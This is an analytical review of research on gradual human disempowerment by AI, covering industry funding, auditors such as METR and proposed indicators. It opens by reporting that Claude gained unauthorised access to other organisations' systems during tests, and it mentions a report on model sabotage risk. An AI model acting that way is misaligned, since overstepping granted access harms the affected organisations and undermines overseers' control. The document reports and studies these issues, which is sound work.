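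Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic admitted that its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the records of one case. Staff found them while gathering transcripts for METR, and the company then widened the search to about 481 million.

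These disclosures make it hard to argue that Anthropic simply conceals problems, but nearly all of them concern dangerous or badly behaved models, the subject Anthropic has always said it exists to deal with. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, regularly warns about AI's risks and calls for rules. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has called this "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". That accusation doesn't explain why a company would reveal that its own filters were off. Still, a company that is frank about its models' failures can be much less curious about whether it has too much influence when they work well.

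### Researchers who join the labs

Several people with expertise in this subject now work for AI companies. Anton Korinek, the University of Virginia economist who helped write the 2025 research agenda on very advanced AI, was among the Anthropic Institute's first hires. Matt Botvinick, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Zoë Hitzig, formerly of OpenAI, also joined. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* reports that the Institute has about 30 staff and that Jack Clark, who leads it, had "no concerns" about its research funding.

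Hitzig had resigned from OpenAI the same week Sharma left Anthropic. She objected to advertising in ChatGPT because people confide in it about their health, relationships and faith, and ads built on those confidences could manipulate them. She wrote that OpenAI "seems to have stopped asking the questions I'd joined to help answer". Her move to a competitor suggests that rivalry between labs gives researchers some protection, since someone who can't pursue a question at one company may be able to at another. That protection extends only to questions that at least one lab is happy to have answered. Anthropic had run a Super Bowl advertisement attacking ads in ChatGPT, so it had little to lose from research on that subject.

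Luke Drago joined Thinking Machines along with his start-up, Workshop Labs, which built models to serve individual users and so combat disempowerment. He and Rudolf Laine still approve projects at MATS, so employees of an AI company can decide what some nonprofit fellows study. So far, Drago and Laine's suggestions don't seem to favour AI companies, which would presumably pay for the data-centre dividend they propose.

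Researchers at AI companies gain access to records, models and computing power that Restrepo or Jedlička could not get. They may also be able to change a product directly. But they depend on an employer with a large stake in what they find. AI companies commonly pay staff partly in shares, so a finding that leads to higher taxes on AI could cost its author money.

Some people give up more independence than others when they move. Hitzig and Botvinick had already worked for labs. Korinek's move matters more for the balance between institutions, because few economists had studied AI that replaces people, and universities need such economists to review the labs' work. An academic who keeps a university post to return to can be franker than one who has given it up. It is too early to judge their independence by what they have published, but a good sign would be research by the Institute that is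 critical of Anthropic's power, and not just of Claude.

People also move from AI labs to nonprofits. Cunningham now works at METR, where he can use what he learned at OpenAI without asking OpenAI's communications staff for approval.

### Industry money in universities

Technology companies also fund academics who stay at universities. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla found that more than half of the tenure-track AI researchers whose funding they could trace at four leading North American universities had received money from large technology companies. In March 2025 OpenAI announced $50 million in grants, computing power and access to its models for a group of 15 research institutions.

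Industry funding mostly affects which questions academics ask. A computer scientist who needs a company's models to run experiments will tend to design experiments on models. Historians of the East India Company don't need or receive anything from OpenAI, so industry funding enlarges the technical part of the field without corrupting the historical part.

Access to company data can have a similar effect. Anthropic chose the groups in its usage-data pilot partly because it already trusted them, and a group that wants to take part again has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. The contract protected inconvenient findings, but it didn't oblige Anthropic to invite critics back. Nothing suggests that the Stanford or Oxford researchers softened their work. The pressure is probably strongest for doctoral students, many of whom hope to work at the companies they study.

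### Donors with shares in AI companies

Nonprofits that study AI get much of their money from early investors in AI. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz of Good Ventures took part. If Anthropic's shares do well, such donors will have more to give. The budget of a group that studies how AI companies weaken everyone else could therefore rise and fall with the value of those companies.

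The personal ties are also close. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Coefficient Giving, works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, sister of its chief executive. Blaze Media's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, is right about this connection, though its talk of a "globalist" plot is worthless. Karnofsky is also listed as an author of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), on the risk that the company's models might sabotage people's work. METR reviewed that report.

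It isn't obvious which way these ties influence donors. A donor with shares in Anthropic might avoid funding research that recommends heavy taxes on AI companies. Yet Tallinn funded several of the groups most worried about AI, including ACS, which someone who only wanted to protect an investment would be unlikely to do. There is no sign that Good Ventures turned Forethought down because of Moskovitz's investments.

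Funders show a clearer preference for research on the models themselves. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. That is roughly 100 times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for ACS in 2025, although METR may spend it over several years. METR does valuable work, but almost all of it is about what AI systems can do and whether companies can control them.

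Nonprofits also have a conflict of interest unrelated to AI companies. A group that raises money to study gradual disempowerment would struggle to raise more after concluding that it is unlikely. Forethought could accommodate Davidson's doubts because it had other subjects to work on, but a group devoted entirely to this one would risk much more of its funding by reaching such a conclusion.

### Governments that need their citizens less

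Governments have the most direct conflict, because they are among the institutions that might stop responding to citizens. If AI ran tax offices, benefit claims and much of the police, ministers would save money and face fewer strikes, leaks and refusals from staff. A government researcher who proposed to measure citizens' loss of leverage would be asking ministers to fund evidence against a change that benefits them.

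The US government has already acted on this interest in its dispute with Anthropic. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, arguing that a supplier able to influence its models was a danger to security. Anthropic sued 17 federal agencies in response, The Decoder reports. Whether or not a private company should set limits on an elected government, officials were trying to remove an obstacle to using AI as they wished.

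A government's own interests can distort every stage of research. Britain's Treasury helped set up the AI Economics Institute, so a forecast of how soon the state could do without taxes on wages would go first to the department that collects the revenue. Ministers can keep analysis unpublished or present job losses as efficiency savings. Governments can also replace officials, as President Trump did with the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

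But different parts of a government have different interests. Legislators still need votes, and officials whose jobs AI might take have a reason to look for problems. A parliamentary committee or national audit office would lose influence if ministries no longer had to explain themselves, so it has a motive to investigate.

### Safeguards

Researchers who preregister a study publish their question and method before they see the data, which makes it harder to hide a bad result or change the question. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) reports a significant benefit in 17 of 30 large American heart-disease trials published before 2000, when registration became standard, and in only 2 of 25 published later. Other changes, such as better existing treatments, may account for some of the drop.

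Preregistration can't help with questions that nobody asks. Outsiders also can't easily verify it at an AI lab, because staff could look through the records before registering a study. A promise to repeat the same measurement and publish the result on a fixed date, whatever it showed, would be more convincing. Anthropic could commit now to rerunning the December 2025 study every December and publishing the results.

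Limits on review rights matter less than one might expect. In 2026, Anthropic had different powers over three pieces of outside work, and it used the broadest one least.

| Work | What Anthropic could do | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic and colleagues' October review | Veto the review or redact any part | Redacted nothing; METR made minor changes after feedback |
| METR's November review | Redact any non-public information | Removed much of the most useful evidence |
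| Usage-data pilot | Review for privacy, misuse, confidentiality and accuracy | Altered or removed a few percent of the material, and withheld the answers to one question |

The sensitivity of the material seems to explain the difference better than the contract's wording does. Even an unused veto may do harm, because authors can soften a draft in advance. However, Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review.

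METR's November terms included a more useful protection, which let METR disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the missing evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, similarly states that, apart from the cases it notes, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can't check the missing evidence, but they know how much they are taking on trust. Universities could ask for the same clause whenever they use a company's data.

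Having several donors protects researchers if one withdraws support, but it gives them less independence if all the donors hold shares in AI companies. Public research councils and foundations with older fortunes would add more independence. METR refuses payment from the companies it evaluates, which removes one conflict of interest. But it accepts access to their models and free use of them, including for its own research and engineering, so a company could still hurt METR by withdrawing these.

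Outside audit is the strongest safeguard against selective release, because the auditor sees what the company left out. Even preparing for an audit can help, as when Anthropic found the overlooked transcripts while preparing them for METR. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

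SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties could not legally audit a company, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR's willingness to say that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration counts against the worry about social ties. The objection about authority is much harder to answer, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. An auditor with legal powers would not have that weakness, but its powers would come from a government, which has its own reasons to prefer some findings.

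## Which arrangements have produced work since 2025?

This section covers fifteen works that first appeared in or after January 2025, are at least as long as a paper, and are mainly about people's loss of influence to AI or how to measure it, whether in society as a whole or for a single user. The candidates came from eight searches of arXiv, eight of the wider web, Collins's reading list, and the publications of the organisations described above. The searches ran to November 2026, excluded news coverage, and did not target the AI Security Institute, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so the count is partial.

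Some newer works extend the original argument. *Memetic Capture* (2026) describes AI displacing people in culture, as makers of stories and music, as curators who decide what spreads, and as the partners with whom others talk through their values. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions that give resources to whatever is most conspicuous will come to see human deliberation as a slow, expensive step and remove it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers a framework for how people could keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI systems.

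Other papers use mathematics or simulation. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models an AI that can only give advice. Its influence grows as the user stops second-guessing it, so a developer who finds before launch that no single answer can do much harm cannot assume this will stay true with use. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) simulates an assistant that helps one person on a grid shared with a bystander. When the assistant could intervene directly and tried to serve the goal it inferred from its user's behaviour, the bystander lost influence in 96% of the generated settings, compared with 27% when it tried to widen its user's options instead. The result is a clear counterexample to the idea that AI loyal to its user is harmless to everyone else, although a simulated grid is very different from a real economy.

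*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) proposes metrics for delegating thinking to AI and tries them on simulated agents whose skills change as they rely on it. Using simulated agents avoids exposing real people to a possibly harmful loss of skill, but how fast the agents' skills decline depends on rules the modellers chose. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) matches a set of teaching objectives to the categories in *Who's in Charge?* Its author admits making the matches after reading that study, which creates a risk of seeing a fit that isn't there.

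| Work | Employers | Known funder | Venue | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues, January 2025 | University, nonprofits, government agency | Czech state (general support) | Preprint, then ICML | Conceptual |
| Krook, 2025 | University | | *AI & Society* | Conceptual |
| Drago and Laine, *The Intelligence Curse*, 2025 | Not confirmed | | Own website | Conceptual |
| *HumanAgencyBench*, 2025 | Nonprofits, universities | | Preprint | Empirical |
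| *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, November 2025 | University of Washington | | Preprint | Formal |
| *Who's in Charge?*, January 2026 | AI lab, ACS, university | | Preprint, then ICML | Empirical |
| *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, February 2026 | Not confirmed | | Preprint | Intervention |
| *Policy myopia*, March 2026 | Not confirmed | | Preprint | Conceptual |
| *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation*, March 2026 | Not confirmed | | Preprint | Formal |
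| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, March 2026 | Universities, nonprofits | | Working draft | Conceptual |
| Moon and Boudreaux, April 2026 | RAND | | RAND report | Formal |
| *Memetic Capture*, June 2026 | Not confirmed | | Preprint | Conceptual |
| *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, June 2026 | Not confirmed | | Preprint | Conceptual |
| *Advice Channel*, August 2026 | Not confirmed | Canadian research council; Coefficient Giving | Preprint | Formal |
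| *Why do we need social singularity?*, August 2026 | Czech Academy of Sciences | Czech education ministry | Preprint | Conceptual |

Of the eight works with confirmed employers, mixed teams produced four and universities alone produced two. RAND, a nonprofit, produced one, and a public research institute produced the other. No AI lab or government department produced one by itself.

The seven unconfirmed works could easily change that ranking. If university staff wrote all of them, universities alone would have nine works and mixed teams would have four. One of the seven, *Advice Channel*, probably came from a university, because the council that helped fund it mainly supports researchers at Canadian universities.

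The pattern is firmer for the kinds of work produced. Eight works are conceptual, four are formal, two are empirical and one is an intervention. Both empirical works came from mixed teams and concern individual users. All the works on the economy, the state or culture are arguments or models. Only *Who's in Charge?* used a data holder's private records, which were Anthropic's.

A looser rule on length would add two pieces from nonprofits, Davidson's notes at Forethought and the MATS project summary by GideonF. A looser rule on subject would add Stanford's study of Claude conversations, which is mainly about how people share work with AI, and a position paper by two employees of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) treats gradual disempowerment as one of three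 dangers of military AI. Fujimoto and Benz wrote the paper in a personal capacity.

### What the count misses

Economists often study the same loss under another name. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) defines human economic power as people's share of all labour income, with the earnings of AI systems counted as labour income too:

P = (human wage × human labour) ÷ (human wage × human labour + AI wage × AI labour)

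If people earn $60 of every $100 paid for work, P is 0.6. The paper assumes that human wages fall exponentially as AI labour grows, and the collapse it predicts follows largely from that assumption. P also leaves out income from capital, so a billionaire without a job would count as powerless. Still, anyone could calculate something like P from national accounts that separated AI's earnings from other income.

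*Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025) makes a related argument about AI that serves as both labour and capital. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) concerns how people would get an income if wages no longer provided most of it. Neither counts here, nor does Restrepo's model of an economy that could do without its workers, because all three are mainly about who gets the money. Another reader might include them. Searching for the word "disempowerment" is also more likely to find work by computer scientists, who post on arXiv, than work by historians and political scientists, who mostly publish in journals and books.

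The totals are not adjusted for size, and universities employ far more researchers than RAND or ACS, so even nine works would be a small output for them. The zeros for labs and governments cover only public work. A lab's analysis of its customers' staffing, or a finance ministry's forecast of what would happen without taxes on wages, might never be published.

The table also counts every work equally, although one influential paper can matter more than several that nobody uses. At least five of the other fourteen works cite the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, and Jedlička's was written largely to dispute it.

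### What the mixed teams gained

The 2025 paper brought together people with university, nonprofit and government-agency jobs. It needed no private data, so it did not depend on any of their employers for access. The team's employers were more varied than its disciplines. Duvenaud's complaint that he was an amateur in history and economics suggests the team would have gained more from adding one historian than from adding another institution.

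*Who's in Charge?* depended on its arrangement, since only Anthropic had the conversations and the preference models. Duvenaud was at Toronto, and Douglas had posts at both Toronto and ACS. The paper also needed someone in the group who cared about disempowerment. Anthropic's later study of personal guidance used similar records to look for flattery, a narrower subject that a product team would want to fix anyway. Sharma cared about the broader question too, judging by what he wrote when he resigned, so the interest in it probably didn't come only from the outside researchers.

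The arrangement also narrowed the research. The *Who's in Charge?* team wanted in principle to measure every form of human disempowerment, but privacy rules limited them to single transcripts, so they defined a form that a single transcript could reveal. *Who's in Charge?* describes the scenario in the 2025 paper as more permanent, structural and pervasive than the one it measured. Two people who had helped write about economies and states therefore studied messages to partners and relatives, because those were the records available.

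The other two mixed teams joined universities with nonprofits and avoided this bargain. *HumanAgencyBench* used invented users, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues needed only political theory and many co-authors. Such teams are easier to set up because they don't have to negotiate over confidential records, but they can't find out what real users do.

### A few people, or the arrangement?

The same people were involved in much of this activity. Duvenaud and Douglas worked on both the 2025 paper and the Claude study, and they mentored GideonF with Krueger and Kulveit. Duvenaud, Ammann, Douglas and Kulveit organised a workshop on life after AGI in July 2025 (Schaeffer, 2025, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*). Duvenaud, Douglas and colleagues announced another for December, with Kulveit again among the organisers (2025, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture,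 and Governance*).

Duvenaud's link with Anthropic also came before the Claude study's main sample, which dates from December 2025. Rob Wiblin introduced him in the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded that August, as a former leader of the company's "alignment evals" team. No source shows that his time there led to the collaboration, but a lab is much more likely to work on sensitive records with a former colleague than with a stranger. If it did, a university that signed an identical agreement without such a person might wait a long time for its first result.

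Stanford's group, however, obtained and published results from Anthropic's data without either man, although Anthropic chose partners it already trusted. Krook, Jedlička, RAND's researchers and the University of Washington group worked without any of the 2025 paper's six authors. The workshops have also drawn a wider group of people. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, the announcement of a third meeting in Berkeley in May 2026, lists ten speakers, one of them tentative. Only Krueger co-wrote the 2025 paper. The others include Michael Muthukrishna, who studies how cultures evolve, and Paul Christiano, whose 2019 essay *What failure looks like* anticipated much of the argument.

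The individuals involved probably explain why the subject exists and why the first study with a lab happened when it did, but neither Duvenaud nor Douglas could have obtained the data from Toronto or Prague alone. Two papers with two authors in common are too few to separate the effects of the people from those of their institutions. A better test would be whether Anthropic repeats the study now that Sharma has left.

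### Douglas's list, eighteen months on

By November 2026, Douglas's list of projects was a year and a half old, and researchers had made a start on most of it.

| What Douglas wanted | Closest work so far | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest objections, with replies | Davidson; Jedlička | A synthesis of the two sides |
| Causes other than competition | *Memetic Capture*; *Policy myopia* | What would still go wrong if a government could stop the competition |
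| Models in which property rights can erode | Restrepo, who leaves them out | Any such model |
| Studies of how groups lost power | None found | All the suggested cases |
| Game theory for groups within groups | Moon and Boudreaux | Groups and members that shape each other |
| Simulated societies | *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* | Hundreds of agents with a culture |
| Tests of a person and an AI together | *HumanAgencyBench* | A score for the pair, with real people |
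| Good and feasible futures | Three workshops | One that the organisers find plausible |
| Indicators of human influence | Moon and Boudreaux | Readings repeated over time |

The request about causes other than competition arose because it bothered Douglas that some readers had misread the 2025 paper as saying only that competition becomes more dangerous after AGI. He thinks that, contrary to this reading, a world government able to regulate competition would not solve the problem, because institutions already contain patterns that seek influence even when no rival forces them to, and because technology can make people self-destructive even when nobody gains from it, as some drugs do. *Memetic Capture* and *Policy myopia* describe such causes in culture and government, but neither tests how much they matter.

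The lack of historical research is harder to excuse, since it doesn't need a lab's permission. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that, as far as he understood it, the English aristocracy owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the early industrialists, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth and ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. If he is right, ownership and connections are weak protection for people the economy no longer needs, including anyone who plans to live off shares in AI companies. A historian could check the claim about absolute wealth against estate records and wills, but nobody on the list of fifteen has tried.

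The workshops have produced discussion of good futures but no agreement on which one to aim for. After the July 2025 meeting, Duvenaud told the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute that nobody had yet proposed "any especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected post-AGI" (Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*). He thought experts speculate too little, perhaps because speculation looks amateurish.

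### The missing indicators

Nobody has published regular measurements of human influence. The planned Gradual Disempowerment Index had not appeared by November 2026. It is meant to turn the dispute into concrete questions that experts and skilled forecasters can answer with probabilities, so that sceptics can disagree without writing a paper.

Good questions for detecting disempowerment are hard to find. Duvenaud once suggested to 80,000 Hours that a steep fall in sexually transmitted disease might be a sign of it, because everyone would be isolated in virtual reality, but better public health would produce the same fall. People's share of national income could also mislead. If human-machine hybrids won the legal right to count as human, the share could stay high while most of the money went to machines. He also compared people to a turkey that takes each day's feed as further proof of the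 farmer's goodwill, until the day it is slaughtered. People's lives could become more comfortable whether or not they still had any power.

Measures of AI adoption are easier to collect but also ambiguous, because AI's role could grow while people's influence grew too. *Tracking AI Influence*, one person's website, is meant to gather indicators of AI's growing role in the economy, culture and society. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that programmers may have AI write all their code and be no less in charge of the result. It suggests adding interviews, or checking how well people can predict what a system will do.

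Work from the second half of 2026 has not closed the gap. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026), Sienicki and Sienicki express the problem as the difference between what AI can do and society's capacity to control it, but concede that neither quantity has an agreed scale. Like Moon and Boudreaux, they stress whether people could take decisions back. An index should cover this as well as today's division of power. Fujimoto and Benz give an example of a mature measurement. Inspectors enforcing a nuclear treaty could measure neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical, and both sides could trust the reading.

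*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes a test that comes closer to that standard than most. Someone plants recommendations that officials ought to reject and counts how many they catch, to see whether they merely approve what an AI recommends. Suppose a benefits office planted 200 such errors a year, and staff caught 180 in the first year and 120 in the third. Even if officials still signed every decision, the catch rate would have fallen from 90% to 60%, far more than chance could explain. A commenter warned that planted errors mostly resemble failures the testers already expect, and that staff may notice a problem but keep quiet for fear of being blamed. Staff keeping quiet matters less for an index of influence, since an official who is afraid to object has lost influence too. An office could run this test with its own staff and records, without needing anything from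 an AI lab.
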